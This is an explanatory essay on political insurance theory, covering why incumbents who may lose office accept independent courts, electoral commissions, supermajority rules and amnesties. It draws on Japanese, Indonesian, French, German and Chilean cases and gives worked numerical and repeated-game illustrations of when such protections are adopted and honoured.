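# Political insurance: why rulers who may lose office build limits on power, and whether AI-secured rule would end the motive

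## Why a ruler might build a check on its own power

Political insurance is a theory in law and political science about why governments accept limits on their own power. It holds that an incumbent (the person, party or coalition now in power) may build a check such as an independent court because it expects to leave office one day and will then want protection from whoever succeeds it. The incumbent accepts a limit now in return for protection later, much as a homeowner pays for fire insurance before any fire.

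Scholars developed the theory mainly by studying courts, especially judicial review, the power of judges to strike down laws or government acts that breach the constitution. Under the older democratic doctrine of parliamentary sovereignty, the elected legislature could make or unmake any law, and nobody had the right to override it. *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (Ginsburg, 2003) describes how that doctrine lost ground after the Second World War, when Europe's experience of elected fascist governments persuaded constitution-writers that a majority could endanger basic liberties. A 1978 survey of the world's constitutions found that only 26 per cent had a designated constitutional court with the power of review. *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts* (Ginsburg, 2002) counted sixty-six systems of judicial review adopted or revived since 1980, forty-seven of which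 used a designated body. These figures have different denominators, so they do not give a growth rate, but they show clearly enough that designated bodies became more common.

### The puzzle of the free judge

A government that controls its courts gains nothing immediately by making them independent, and independent judges can block its laws and rule for its opponents. Ramseyer and Rasmusen (2001), in *Why Are Japanese Judges So Conservative in Politically Charged Cases?*, frame this as a puzzle about agents. Voters elect politicians to deliver policies, and politicians hire bureaucrats to carry them out. Politicians watch those bureaucrats carefully because they want to stay in office and voters expect results. Judges are agents too, and in most countries politicians appoint them. The puzzle is why politicians would discipline bureaucrats but not judges, and why voters would re-elect politicians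 who let judges block the policies those voters asked for.

The puzzle concerns de facto independence, the independence that judges have in practice. De jure independence, which the law promises, is easy to grant and is weak evidence of de facto independence. Japan's constitution guarantees that all judges are independent in the exercise of their conscience, and modern governments generally profess the same principle, yet Ramseyer and Rasmusen found that certain rulings damaged Japanese judges' careers.

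Public demand for rights does not explain why some countries have strong courts and others do not. In Ginsburg, Yeh and colleagues (2008), *Judicial Review in New Democracies*, the transcript of a roundtable in Taiwan on the book of the same name, Ginsburg asked whether Zimbabweans cared less about their rights because a dictatorship controlled their court, and said he did not think so. A common account holds that people cared more about their rights after 1945 and that politicians created courts because citizens demanded them. Some economists similarly argue that the people hire politicians as agents and set judges to watch them. Ginsburg doubts that constitution-writers serve citizens so faithfully. Citizens have trouble organising to monitor a constitutional negotiation, since each has to do the work of watching while everyone shares the benefit, and this leaves the politicians who draft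 the text room to look after themselves. A theory therefore needs to explain why people with the power to refuse a court agree to one.

### Lasting bargains and likely losers

William Landes and Richard Posner gave an influential early answer in their 1975 article *The Independent Judiciary in an Interest-Group Perspective*. They treated a law as the product of a bargain between legislators and an interest group. The group will offer more for a law that lasts. If judges follow whichever party governs, a later government can get them to interpret the law away, so the group will offer less. Suppose a subsidy brings its recipients 10 a year. Ignoring interest, it is worth 10 to them if the courts will undo it after one year and 50 if the courts will uphold it for five. Independent judges who uphold the original bargain therefore raise what politicians can collect for the law now. The argument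 holds whether or not those politicians lose office.

The argument that independent courts preserve legislative bargains is weakest on repeal. A court can stop an agency from ignoring a statute, but it cannot stop the next legislature from replacing that statute, and that legislature also controls the judges' salaries and budget. Ginsburg therefore accepts the argument for the control of administrative agencies but rejects it as a general account. Ramseyer and Rasmusen add that it depends on judges reading statutes as the enacting politicians would have wished, and empirical studies have tended not to find that they do. *Independent Judiciary and Rent Seeking*, a study of the Indian constitution, reports that independent courts in India blocked transfers of wealth that the legislature had granted, obstructing the bargains they were supposed to preserve. Parliament wanted those bargains to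 last, so it amended the constitution to put a list of favoured laws, the Ninth Schedule, beyond judicial review.

J. Mark Ramseyer, a scholar of Japanese law, shifted the question from how long laws last to how long governments last. In *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts* (1994), he argued that politicians will keep courts independent when they expect elections to continue and expect to lose some of them. A party that expects to win every election would give up control of the judges and get nothing in return. If elections may stop, a party that gives up control of the courts risks letting a rival take them permanently. Ramseyer and Rasmusen later restated the reasoning from the majority's point of view. The majority could add to its power by constraining judges, but the opposition may later do the same to it.

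Japan was the leading example. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) controlled the legislature from 1955 to 1993 and could reasonably expect to keep control. LDP prime ministers appointed the Supreme Court justices, and an office that answers to the Supreme Court, the Secretariat, manages the careers of lower-court judges. These judges move every three years or so, and the Secretariat chooses their next post and sets the pace of their pay rises. An American federal trial judge usually keeps the same court, city and salary scale whatever he or she decides. Ramseyer and Rasmusen followed about 400 Japanese judges after rulings in politically charged cases, and used measures of seniority, ability and effort to separate the effects of politics from those of merit. Judges who deferred to the ruling party got better posts than those who did not, and judges who issued injunctions against the national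 government got worse ones. Among roughly 500 judges hired during the 1960s, members of a leftist group also appeared to climb the pay scale more slowly.

These findings show that de jure and de facto judicial independence can differ. They are weaker evidence of which motive was at work, because Ramseyer and Rasmusen list three reasons for keeping judges independent and none applied to the LDP. The party did not need independent courts to make its promises credible, since its leaders held safe seats and had long careers to protect. It did not need lawsuits to learn of misbehaving officials, since its members' local support groups already passed on complaints. It also expected to keep winning elections. Landes and Posner would predict dependent courts under such a party, and so would Ramseyer.

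The LDP's fall in 1993 offered a way to tell the motives apart. The party returned to government in a coalition in 1994 and regained the post of prime minister in 1996, but it now had to consider that it might lose again. On Ramseyer's argument, its interest in controlling judges should have weakened. *The Case for Managed Judges* (Ramseyer and Rasmusen 2005) compared judicial careers before and after the upheaval and found surprisingly little change. The theory's best-known example therefore fits it well for the years of LDP dominance but poorly for the years just after. Ramseyer and Rasmusen point to a benefit unrelated to party advantage, which is that closely managed judges give uniform rulings, so people can predict the result of a trial and settle out of court. Their critic John Haley doubts that LDP politicians were behind the pattern, and stresses how little they openly intervened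 and how freely the Supreme Court ran the lower courts. If he is right, a change in the party's prospects would not be expected to alter much. The few years of uncertainty may also have been too short to have an effect, since a prime minister could influence careers only through appointments to the top.

### Ginsburg's insurance model

Repeal is also a problem for Ramseyer's argument, because a successor that finds independent courts inconvenient might end their independence. Tom Ginsburg, an American scholar of comparative law, responded by applying the argument to constitutions. Constitutions are difficult to amend, and a government that manipulates a constitutional court suffers politically, so constitutional protection is harder to remove than protection in an ordinary statute. Whether these deterrents are strong enough to restrain a successor is a separate question, which Rasmusen and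 Ramseyer (2001), in *When are Judges and Bureaucrats Left Independent?*, and Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, both approached through repeated competition between parties.

Ginsburg describes constitution-making as a two-stage game. The designers first choose the institutions, then compete in an election, decided partly by chance, to govern under them. A party confident of winning will want few constraints, while one that doubts its chances will want a constitutional court as another place to challenge the winner. Ginsburg calls strong judicial review a minimax strategy, meaning a choice that keeps the worst outcome as mild as possible.

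The court also helps the parties reach agreement. Two traders who distrust each other may still sign a contract if an insurer covers part of the risk. Similarly, parties negotiating a constitution may all accept a court that reduces what the loser suffers, even if they don't trust each other and can't be sure who will hold power afterwards. Ginsburg's extreme example is South Korea in 1987, where three parties negotiated and none could be sure of winning the legislature.

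A court is also inexpensive because it needs only a few judges and a small staff. A second legislative chamber might protect minorities equally well, but it needs far more. Ginsburg calls this "cheap minoritarianism". Courts are sometimes ineffectual, just as insurers sometimes go bankrupt, but a partial safeguard can still be worth a small expense.

Hong Sik Cho of Seoul National University observed at the 2008 roundtable that power has been divided in many times and places without judges gaining from it, so division alone cannot explain why a court, rather than some other body, came to fill the role. Ginsburg's point about cost partly answers this objection. He also mentions imitation, since a country is more likely to adopt a constitutional court once one has succeeded elsewhere. But imitation is a different cause from insurance, and it could spread courts among parties that feel no need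 for insurance.

Narufumi Kadomatsu of Kobe University noted that insurance has to benefit the insurer as well as the customer, and asked what judges, as the insurers, gain from challenging powerful governments. He also doubted that Japan's main parties saw the courts' protection as worth having. A court can be quite independent and still protect little that a party fears losing. In 2002, for example, the Japanese Supreme Court struck down limits on the state's liability for registered and special-delivery mail, but this important constitutional ruling did not make the front page of the *Asahi Shimbun*, a major newspaper.

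### How insurance differs from precommitment

Landes and Posner's argument belongs to a wider group of arguments about what scholars call precommitment, which means limiting one's own future choices so that others will trust one's promises. A government that cannot easily go back on a promise can get more in return for making it. A party that seeks political insurance, by contrast, wants to limit a future government that it does not control. The same limits apply to the party if it wins, but it accepts them as a drawback of the arrangement.

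Both motives may produce the same institution, so observers cannot tell them apart by reading the constitution. Ginsburg instead compared what each theory predicts when a dominant party is so far ahead that it expects to keep governing. If precommitment is the motive, a larger dominant party should go with a stronger court, because the small parties fear that it will win and override their interests, and they will not enter the bargain without a firm commitment. The insurance theory predicts that the court will be weaker when the dominant party is larger, because that party expects to govern and wants as few limits as possible.

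The two predictions rest on different assumptions about bargaining power. The precommitment prediction depends on the dominant party needing the small parties' consent. If the dominant party can adopt the constitution alone, their fears matter little and it can follow its own preference. The size of the largest party is therefore a rough test, and it works best where that size also determines who can block the constitution. Ginsburg applied this test to eighteen countries and found independent and powerful courts where politics was divided or deadlocked, which fits the insurance prediction.

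Ginsburg also claims that the insurance theory has the advantage of explaining why judicial review spread at the same time as democracy. Elections create uncertainty about who will govern, and that uncertainty creates demand for protection. "Autocrats have no need for judicial review," he writes. But the timing is rather weak support, because growing concern for rights and simple imitation would have produced it too. He also observes in his own book that regimes with no intention of submitting to constitutional control invoke constitutionalism as well.

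### The incumbent's calculation

Ginsburg states that designers will choose judicial review if, and only if, the expected cost of losing an election exceeds its agency costs. The expected cost is the probability of losing multiplied by the average cost of a loss. The agency costs of judicial review are what designers lose because judges do not always decide as the designers would like.

A simple version with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together. It is an illustration, and neither Ginsburg nor anyone else has measured these quantities for a real government in this form. Four terms are needed:

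- *p*, the chance that the incumbent loses office;
- *L*, the severity of loss, or how much the incumbent stands to lose by leaving office without protection;
- *q*, the coverage, or the share of that loss which the institution would prevent;
- *c*, the cost of constraint, or what the incumbent gives up while in office because the check also binds it.

If the incumbent loses, the institution saves it *qL*. If it stays, the institution costs it *c*. A risk-neutral incumbent, one that cares only about the average result, will accept the check when

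*pqL* > (1 − *p*)*c*.

Let *L* be 100, *q* 0.5 and *c* 20. The decision then turns on the chance of losing.

| Chance of losing office (*p*) | Expected protection (*pqL*) | Expected cost ((1 − *p*)*c*) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | Declines |
| 0.1 | 5 | 18 | Declines |
| about 0.29 | about 14 | about 14 | Indifferent |
| 0.5 | 25 | 10 | Accepts |
| 0.9 | 45 | 2 | Accepts |

Rearranging the inequality shows that the incumbent accepts the court when *p* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *qL*), which here is 20/70, or about 0.29. An incumbent with a 10% chance of losing office would therefore reject the court, while one with a 50% chance would accept it.

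The other terms can matter as much as the odds. If the incumbent would lose 400 instead of 100 by leaving office, perhaps because it would face prison as well as the loss of its policies, the threshold falls to about 0.09, and the incumbent with one chance in ten of losing now accepts the court. If the court would prevent only a fifth of the original loss, the threshold rises to 0.5. Two governments with the same opinion polls can therefore reach opposite decisions, and a researcher who looks only at electoral competition will miss the reason. If *p* is zero, however, the left side of the inequality is zero, so no loss is large enough to make the incumbent accept.

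The right side of the condition depends on when the incumbent decides. Multiplying *c* by (1 − *p*) suits parties writing a constitution before an election, because the court will bind them only if they win. A government that frees the courts in the middle of its term is certain to be bound, and immediately, so the condition becomes *pqL* > *c*. If *c* is 20, the threshold for *p* rises from 0.29 to 0.4. Other things equal, a sitting government should therefore need a greater fear of defeat to accept the check than a party at a constitutional convention would.

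Ginsburg also notes that judicial review becomes more attractive to its designers the more loyal they expect the judges to be. In the example, judges who share the incumbent's outlook might reduce the cost *c* from 20 to 5, which would lower the threshold to about 0.09. The incumbent would be more willing to set up a court, but that court might be less of a check.

### What risk aversion adds

People usually buy insurance because they dislike risk. A homeowner pays somewhat more than the average loss from fire to avoid the small chance of ruin. Ginsburg's political example is a party that would rather govern for one year with certainty than take a one-in-four chance of governing for four. Both options average one year in office, so a risk-neutral party would have no preference. A party that prefers the sure year is risk-averse, and will also give up some power to make a spell in opposition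 less damaging.

Ginsburg does not think his theory requires risk aversion. He argues that even a risk-neutral party with a one-in-four chance of governing will value judicial review, because it is more likely than not to be out of power. That conclusion holds in many cases, but the party's choice also depends on how burdensome the court's limits are in office and how well the court protects it out of office. In the illustration, a risk-neutral incumbent accepts the court at a 30 per cent chance of losing, when it is still the favourite. If the limits were more burdensome or the protection weaker, it might refuse even at a 60 per cent chance.

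Risk aversion lowers the chance of losing office at which an incumbent will accept a court. The incumbent in the example might value staying in office unconstrained at 100 and leaving it unprotected at 0. With the court in place, staying is worth 80 and leaving is worth 50. One standard way to represent dislike of risk is to compare the square roots of these values, which makes a fall from 50 to 0 count much more than a fall from 100 to 50. On that scale, the incumbent accepts the court once its chance of losing passes about 13 per cent, compared with 29 per cent if it is indifferent to risk. Stephenson gives risk aversion a larger role than Ginsburg does. In Stephenson's model, support for independent courts lasts only if the parties are sufficiently risk-averse.

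Ordinary insurance also creates moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. Ginsburg suggests that a party protected by judicial review might try less hard to win the next election, since defeat would hurt it less. He presents this as a possible parallel, and his theory does not depend on it.

### Why the likeliest losers may go without

On expected value alone, the party most certain to lose should want protection most. With a 90 per cent chance of defeat, the incumbent in the example expects to gain 45 from a court and give up 2. But that party may be unable to get a court, because a constitution needs the agreement of whoever can block it, and a party that everyone expects to lose has little to offer in exchange.

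Suppose that two parties face the figures in the example, that one of them will govern, and that both must consent to the check. If one party has a 90 per cent chance of losing, the other will decline, because it would give up 18 for protection worth 5. At even odds both accept. With these numbers, they agree only while each party's chance of losing is between about 29 and 71 per cent. In real negotiations, a likely winner may concede a court in return for something else, such as a quick settlement or a stronger presidency. But the example shows why theorists in this tradition expect strong courts where politics is evenly divided, and weaker ones where one side is almost certain to lose.

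A sitting government can reform the courts before it leaves office without its rival's consent, provided that it still has a majority and enough time. So far *p* has been a fixed number, but a government that controls the judges may be able to improve its chances of staying in office, for instance by having a rival disqualified. *Judges and Politicians*, a chapter on theories of judicial independence, argues that this happens in regimes that are neither consolidated democracies nor consolidated autocracies. It proposes that political competition reduces judicial independence in these regimes, because weak incumbents need subservient courts more than strong ones do.

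The same illustrative figures show how that can happen. An incumbent with even odds of losing faces an expected loss of 50 without a court. With one, the expected loss is 35, made up of 25 for the half of the loss that the court does not cover, weighted by the odds, and 10 for the constraint. The incumbent should therefore free the judges. But if controlling the judges cuts its chance of losing from 50 to 30 per cent, keeping control leaves an expected loss of only 30. That is less than 35, so the incumbent keeps control even though it is worried about defeat.

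## What rulers insure and which institutions protect it

The illustration used a single number, *L*, for everything an incumbent loses by leaving office without protection. Real incumbents can lose several different things, and an institution that protects one of them may not protect the others. *The Forms and Limits of Constitutions as Political Insurance* (Dixon and Ginsburg 2017) distinguishes risks to the person, to policy and to power. *Refining Political Insurance* (Dramanda 2025) applies this scheme to Indonesia's Constitutional Court, and the scheme is also useful for comparing courts with other institutions.

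### Person, policy and power

Insurance for the person protects former rulers and their associates from prosecution, exile or death. For 113 transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004, Albertus and Menaldo (2014), in *Dealing with Dictators*, recorded what happened to the last undemocratic leader within a year of leaving office. Nineteen leaders, or 17 per cent, went into exile, went to prison or died violently. Ferdinand Marcos fled the Philippines in 1986, and a firing squad shot Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania in 1989. The one-year limit probably understates the danger. Augusto Pinochet of Chile counts as unpunished because he gave up the presidency in 1990 and British police did not arrest him until 1998, in London on a Spanish warrant.

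A government may also fear that its successor will reverse its policies. Ginsburg finds this fear among Israel's secular politicians in the early 1990s. A secular elite, mainly of European Jewish descent, had long dominated the country's politics, but an ultra-Orthodox party was gaining support and mass immigration from the former Soviet Union had made elections harder to predict. Parliament passed two Basic Laws protecting civil rights. On Ginsburg's reading, these let the Supreme Court strike down laws that conflicted with them, which protected the elite's values from later majorities. In return, secular governments would also have to answer to the court.

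For many parties, a fair chance of winning back office is the most important thing to protect. Without it, a party that loses one election might then have its candidates disqualified and the electoral districts redrawn against it. Verdugo (2020), in *The fall of the Constitution's political insurance*, describes this kind of insurance as protection for the political rights of likely losers. Limits on re-election can provide it by keeping a popular president out of the next contest. In a 2016 referendum, Bolivian voters refused to lift the limit that kept Evo Morales from seeking a fourth term. Verdugo (2017), in *How the Bolivian Constitutional Court Helped the Morales Regime*, argues that the court then helped Morales's government break that protection.

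People with different fears will want different institutions. A finance minister with a clean record may worry about a tax reform but not about prison, while a general whose troops killed demonstrators may worry about little except prison. They might even disagree about courts, because impartial judges protect an innocent politician from invented charges, but a guilty one would do better with an amnesty or judges he controls. The coverage *q* that an independent court offers against prosecution therefore depends on what the incumbent has done, and for some incumbents it is negative.

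### How a court's design changes its coverage

A court can act against all of these losses. It can acquit a former minister, strike down a law that reverses a protected policy, or restore a candidate the government has barred. Ginsburg assesses court designs by their accuracy, meaning how reliably judges recognise a breach of the original constitutional bargain.

The method of appointment is among the most important choices. If the president alone chooses every judge, the incumbent's party has friendly judges while it holds the presidency but little need of them. After it loses, the next president fills the vacancies, and the party must increasingly rely on judges who owe their posts to its rival. Parties that never win the presidency are never protected. Ginsburg concludes that when one body appoints the whole court, nobody can presume that the court will constrain that body, and the insurance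 rationale loses its appeal. A president who fills the bench with allies just before a defeat may gain some protection, but other parties still have none.

Most constitutions therefore divide the choice. Under what Ginsburg calls a cooperative system, two bodies must agree on each judge, as when an American president nominates and the Senate confirms. A party that controls either body can block the other side's partisans, though repeated refusals leave seats empty. Under a representative system, several bodies each choose some of the judges without needing the others' consent. This fills seats promptly, but it protects a losing party only if its rival does not control most of the appointing bodies. In Indonesia, the executive, the legislature and the judiciary each propose three of the Constitutional Court's nine judges, so a coalition that holds both the presidency and the legislature can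 choose six.

Germany adds a voting threshold. Each house of parliament chooses half of the Federal Constitutional Court by a two-thirds majority, so a party with just over a third of the votes can block a candidate it distrusts. As a result, when Ginsburg wrote, the three main parties had informally divided the seats among themselves. Such a rule protects an incumbent that expects to shrink to 40 per cent of parliament, but the incumbent gives up the power to choose judges alone while it still has a majority.

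Long judicial terms protect a party for longer after it loses office. If judges serve for twelve years, as in Germany, and elections come every four, a party could spend two full terms out of office and still have judges on the bench who were appointed shortly before its defeat. Short renewable terms weaken this protection because a judge who wants another term has to please whoever can grant it, which is why a party that expects to govern for decades would prefer them. "Lifetime" appointments are not always the longest in practice, because nearly all such systems have a retirement age of 65 to 70. A loyal lawyer appointed at 63 may therefore serve for less time than a judge with a nine-year term.

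Even well-chosen judges cannot help a losing party that has no way of bringing a case. France's constitution of 1958 created a Constitutional Council that could examine bills only before they became law, and only at the request of a few office-holders. Ginsburg attributes these limits to Charles de Gaulle's confidence in his own popularity. De Gaulle wanted a check on parliament but did not want citizens to challenge his government. In 1974 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, whose small party governed in coalition, initiated an amendment that let minority groups in parliament refer bills as well. His party would need that right once it was out of power, but the amendment constrained his own government immediately, because his opponents could use the right too and often did.

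Wide access does not guarantee success. Between 1981 and 1992 the French council found fault with 52 per cent of the laws it examined, whereas only about 2 per cent of the constitutional petitions that Germans filed up to 1991 succeeded. The higher French rate does not mean that parties out of power were better protected in France, because parliamentary groups learn which cases are worth bringing, while citizens can petition cheaply and file many hopeless claims. A French government could also amend a rejected bill before it took effect, so defeat set it back less. The German arrangement helps a party out of power because individuals and campaign groups can bring cases too, and because the court can review a law already in use, when harms may appear that nobody noticed in the draft.

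The number of judges is less obviously connected to protection. More judges may reach better decisions by pooling their judgement, but they also take longer and may leave the work to one another. Whether the constitution fixes the number may matter more, because a successor that can add seats can outvote the existing judges without removing any of them. Yet in Ginsburg's eighteen-country test, the number of judges varied with the strength of the leading party more clearly than term length or access did, which is a problem for the explanation that rulers design courts for protection.

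### Electoral commissions

An independent electoral commission mainly insures rulers against the loss of power. It takes control of the voter roll, the count and sometimes election disputes away from the government, so that a party in opposition can still win.

A government that controls the electoral roll can change the electorate before anyone votes. If two parties each have four million supporters and officials strike off 5 per cent of one party's, the other starts with a lead of 200,000. Publishing the roll early gives parties time to find missing names and have them restored. A common safeguard at the count is to let party agents watch at each polling station and take away a signed copy of the result. A party with enough agents can add up the copies and compare its total with the official one. But whoever decides disputes can undo these safeguards by dismissing valid complaints or annulling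 results in districts that the opposition won.

Giving up the electoral machinery, like giving up control of the judges, can make the incumbent's defeat more likely. If control cuts the chance of losing from 50 to 30 per cent, as in the earlier example, the commission is worth accepting only if it prevents more than two-fifths of what the incumbent would lose by defeat, and more still if it has other drawbacks. That is possible if the incumbent cares mostly about returning to office and expects its rival to rig future elections. It is much less likely if the incumbent expects to be in prison by then.

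There is less evidence on why incumbents accept electoral bodies than on why they accept courts. Outside Mexico, Indonesia offers a partial test, because its Constitutional Court hears election disputes, though a separate commission runs the vote. President Soeharto resigned in 1998, after three decades of authoritarian rule, amid an economic crisis and mass protests. Forty-eight parties took part in the 1999 election, and none won a majority. The PDIP, led by Megawati Soekarnoputri, came first with 154 of 462 seats, ahead of Golkar, the party of the old regime, with 120. An assembly composed mainly of legislators chose the president, and a coalition that wanted to keep out both front-runners won the post for Abdurrahman Wahid, whose party had 51 seats. The assembly removed him in 2001, and Megawati took over. Constitutional amendments that year provided for the court and allowed a president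 to be removed only for a breach of law, with the court ruling on whether a breach had occurred.

Dramanda shows that Golkar and the military faction consistently opposed this court, although on the simplest version of the theory they should have wanted it, as declining incumbents. The PDIP proposed a court with a role in impeachment because it had just gained the presidency and feared that Megawati would be removed from office as Wahid had been. Dramanda concludes that any party, not only a weakened old elite, may seek protection during an uncertain transition.

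Opposition pressure explains part of the outcome. Protests had pushed the political elite into amending the constitution, and civil-society groups wanted safeguards against a return to authoritarian rule. But it does not explain why the president's own party, the PDIP, was so keen on the impeachment clause. The party held only a third of the seats, and a hostile majority had just removed a president, so fear of losing office explains its choice better. But a rule that makes presidents harder to remove lowers *p*, the chance of losing office, rather than reducing the damage after a loss, as insurance does. The PDIP's concern about impeachment is therefore weak evidence that it wanted a neutral judge of elections.

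The court's early decisions do not settle the question either. Simon Butt, a scholar of Indonesian law, doubted the insurance explanation partly because he found no decision that benefited the court's founders among 465 cases about the 2004 elections. For example, the court dismissed a petition from Wiranto, Golkar's presidential candidate. Dramanda replies that insurance against rigged elections requires an independent court, which need not favour its founders. This is fair, since an honest count does not guarantee anyone victory. But a court that politicians created only because of public pressure might have produced the same record. To tell the motives apart, a researcher would need to know what party leaders expected from the court when they agreed to it.

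A neutral electoral body may also help incumbents while they are in office. ConstitutionNet (2019) credits an impartial electoral court and a functioning constitutional tribunal with securing broad legitimacy for Bolivia's 2009 constitutional reform amid street mobilisation and political violence. A winner can govern more easily when opponents accept the result because they trust the electoral body. This lowers *c*, the cost of constraint, and could persuade a government to accept such a body even if it has little fear of losing.

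### Protections for minorities

Some protections give a losing party power of its own, so it does not have to rely on a neutral body to protect it. A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority, often two-thirds, for certain decisions. If changing the constitution takes two-thirds of a 100-seat parliament, a party that falls from 55 seats to 34 can still block changes it fears. The rule mainly protects policies, and only those already in place, since a party with 34 seats can stop a change but cannot enact one. The drawback is that the party cannot pass its own amendments alone while it still has 55 seats.

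Proportional representation gives parties seats roughly in line with their votes. Where the leading candidate in each district wins, a party with 30 per cent of the vote spread evenly across the country may get hardly any seats. Under proportional representation it would get about 30 per cent of them, enough to stay in politics and bargain over coalitions. But at its peak, with 45 per cent of the vote, the same party might have won an outright majority under the district system, while under proportional representation it would have to share power. An established party that expects support for its rivals to surge can therefore gain by switching to proportional representation beforehand.

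Reserved seats guarantee representation however people vote. The constitution that Chile's democracy inherited from Pinochet in 1990 made figures from the old regime senators for life and let the armed forces choose their own head. Its electoral system also favoured the right, because each district elected two members and a list had to win twice as many votes as the runner-up to take both seats. In a two-way race, a list with a little over a third of the vote could therefore win half the seats. These rules protected policy and power, and the influence they left to the armed forces helped to protect persons as well. They hardly limited Pinochet while he ruled, because they mattered only once competitive elections had returned.

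Federalism protects a party that loses nationally but remains strong in one region. The party keeps offices and a budget there, and it may be able to obstruct national policy, as some provinces could after South Africa's settlement. When the party governs nationally, regions run by its rivals can obstruct it in turn. A party whose support is spread evenly gains little from federalism. Outgoing rulers may even prefer weak local governments. Albertus and Menaldo expected constitutions inherited from a dictatorship to help powerful interests control local politics, and they associate such constitutions with a lack of local autonomy.

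They also tested whether these constitutions protect the rulers who leave them behind. Of 54 leaders whose countries entered democracy under an inherited autocratic constitution, five (about 9 per cent) suffered exile, prison or death within a year, compared with 14 of the other 59 (about 24 per cent). The difference remained after they controlled for each leader's background, national income and war. The protection was not complete. Slobodan Milošević of Serbia went to prison within a year of losing power in 2000, although his country had kept its constitution.

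A ruler strong enough to impose a constitution may also be strong enough to escape punishment without one. Albertus and Menaldo tried to address this by using the state's capacity and the strength of the legislature before the transition to predict which rulers could leave a constitution behind. This works only if those conditions affect punishment only through the constitution, which is hard to establish. Some of their cases also make the protection look stronger than it probably was, because the leaders who left constitutions behind and went unpunished include prime ministers of Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden between 1894 and 1911, who can hardly have been in much danger of prison.

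This kind of protection can last only as long as the constitution that contains it. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, argue that vetoes, upper chambers and unequal districts help democracy survive by leaving each side better off inside the bargain than outside it. But they also estimate that democratic constitutions have a half-life of sixteen years, so a party facing a long spell in opposition cannot assume that its protection will last that long.

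### Central banks, information laws and amnesties

Scholars have tested the insurance explanation much less on these institutions than on courts. An independent central bank protects economic policy by setting interest rates without orders from ministers, so a successor cannot easily fund its promises by having the bank create money. The incumbent gives up the same power, and with it the ability to order lower interest rates before the next election. Ginsburg cites evidence that central banks become more independent as politicians' time horizons shorten. This fits insurance better than precommitment, because a government that expects to leave soon gains little from making its own promises more credible. But weak governments may also be most exposed to pressure from foreign lenders, who could demand an independent bank for their own reasons.

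Freedom-of-information laws require officials to release documents on request. A governing party can already read the files, but it loses that access when it leaves office. The law restores some of it, which helps the party expose its successor's misconduct and compete for votes. While the party still governs, journalists and opponents can use the law against it. Such a law can therefore serve as insurance for power, but its existence is weak evidence of that motive, since a government may pass one to calm voters after a scandal and then answer requests slowly.

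An amnesty bars prosecution for specified acts. It can protect a guilty leader, which an impartial court would not do, and it limits the incumbent very little in office. If *c* were 1 instead of 20 in the original example, with the other figures unchanged, the incumbent would accept the protection at any chance of losing above about 2 per cent. Even a ruler who feels quite safe might therefore want an amnesty, although asking for one may suggest that he expects to fall. But opponents have good reason to promise immunity while they need the ruler to leave and to withdraw it afterwards, which Albertus and Menaldo regard as the basic obstacle to such deals. A domestic amnesty also does not bind foreign courts, as Pinochet's arrest in London showed.

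## Why the next government would honour the protection

Opponents can promise an amnesty and later withdraw it, which illustrates a general weakness of political insurance. An incumbent needs the protection only after losing office, when the successor controls the legislature, the budget and the police. A homeowner can sue an insurer that refuses to pay, but a party out of power cannot sue if the new government has closed the court.

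Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, traces the doubt back to Thomas Hobbes, who reasoned that a sovereign that can repeal laws can free itself from any law that troubles it. Constitutional lawyers usually answer that courts will enforce the limits. Levinson objects, quoting Stephenson, that this leaves unexplained why "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels". James Madison, one of the main designers of the United States Constitution, thought that written rights alone would be mere "parchment barriers". He hoped to make the constitution enforce itself by giving power to officials whose own interests would lead them to defend it. Levinson points out that this works only if those officials keep the right interests and nobody can easily take their power away, and that Madison didn't explain why either condition would hold.

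Scholars of political insurance were slow to study why the next government would honour the protection. Epperly's *The Political Foundations of Judicial Independence in Dictatorship and Democracy* (2019) has a section titled "Binding Future Rulers: Examining the Unexamined".

### Restraint between parties that expect to alternate

Stephenson argues that the successor would honour the protection because it can expect to lose office too. A government that abolishes the court can act without judicial limits now, but after its next defeat, so can its rival. Competing parties therefore use the court to restrain each other. Stephenson argues that they keep supporting it only if politics is competitive enough, judicial doctrine is moderate enough, and the parties are both risk-averse and forward-looking. He derives these conditions from a formal model, and a preliminary statistical test supported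 them.

A repeated game shows how such restraint can hold. The numbers are invented, and the game is not Stephenson's model. Two parties compete term after term, and in each term a party governs with chance *w*, regardless of who governed before. A court lowers the value of governing from 1 to 0.8 and raises the value of being out of office from 0 to 0.5. If either party ever breaks the court, neither will restrain itself again.

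At even odds, a party averages 0.65 a term with the court and 0.5 without it. Breaking the court while in office therefore gains it 0.2 immediately and costs it 0.15 in every later term. How much those later terms matter depends on the discount factor *δ*, the weight a party gives to the next term compared with the present one. A *δ* of 1 means that it cares about both equally, and a *δ* of 0 means that it cares only about the present. Restraint holds if

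0.15 × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 0.2,

which is true when *δ* is at least 4/7, or about 0.57. For other odds, the cost of a breach in each later term is 0.5 − 0.7*w*, and the condition becomes *δ* ≥ 2/(7(1 − *w*)).

| Chance of governing in each term (*w*) | Lowest discount factor that sustains restraint | Highest annual discount rate, with four-year terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.57 | about 13% |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | about 8% |
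| 0.7 | 0.95 | about 1% |
| about 0.71 or more | None | None |

The protection lasts only if the stronger party is patient enough to honour it. If the odds are 60 to 40, the weaker party will respect the court at any discount factor above 0.48, but the stronger party needs one above 0.71. Once a party expects to govern more than about 71 per cent of the time, no amount of patience is enough, because it does better on average without the court. This is the same threshold as the 29 per cent chance of losing in the original illustration. A perfectly patient government cares about its average over all future terms, so it judges the court much as a party at a constitutional convention would. A less patient government gives extra weight to the current term, when the court constrains it, so it keeps to the bargain over a narrower range of odds.

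Two of the assumptions make restraint look easier to sustain than it may be. The first is that the parties never return to restraint after a breach. If they returned after one term without the court, a party with even odds of governing would gain 0.2 from the breach and then lose only 0.15, so even a perfectly patient party would break the rules. If they returned after two terms, restraint would require a discount factor of at least 0.76. The second assumption is that breaking the court does not help a party stay in power. If control of the judges raised its chance of governing from 50 to 65 per cent in every later term, it would average 0.65 without the court, the same as with it, and would have no reason to hold back, however patient it was.

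Attacking the court can also be a stable outcome. If each party expects the other to break the court at the first opportunity, each does best to break it first. Two countries with equally close elections could therefore end up with very different courts if their parties started with different expectations.

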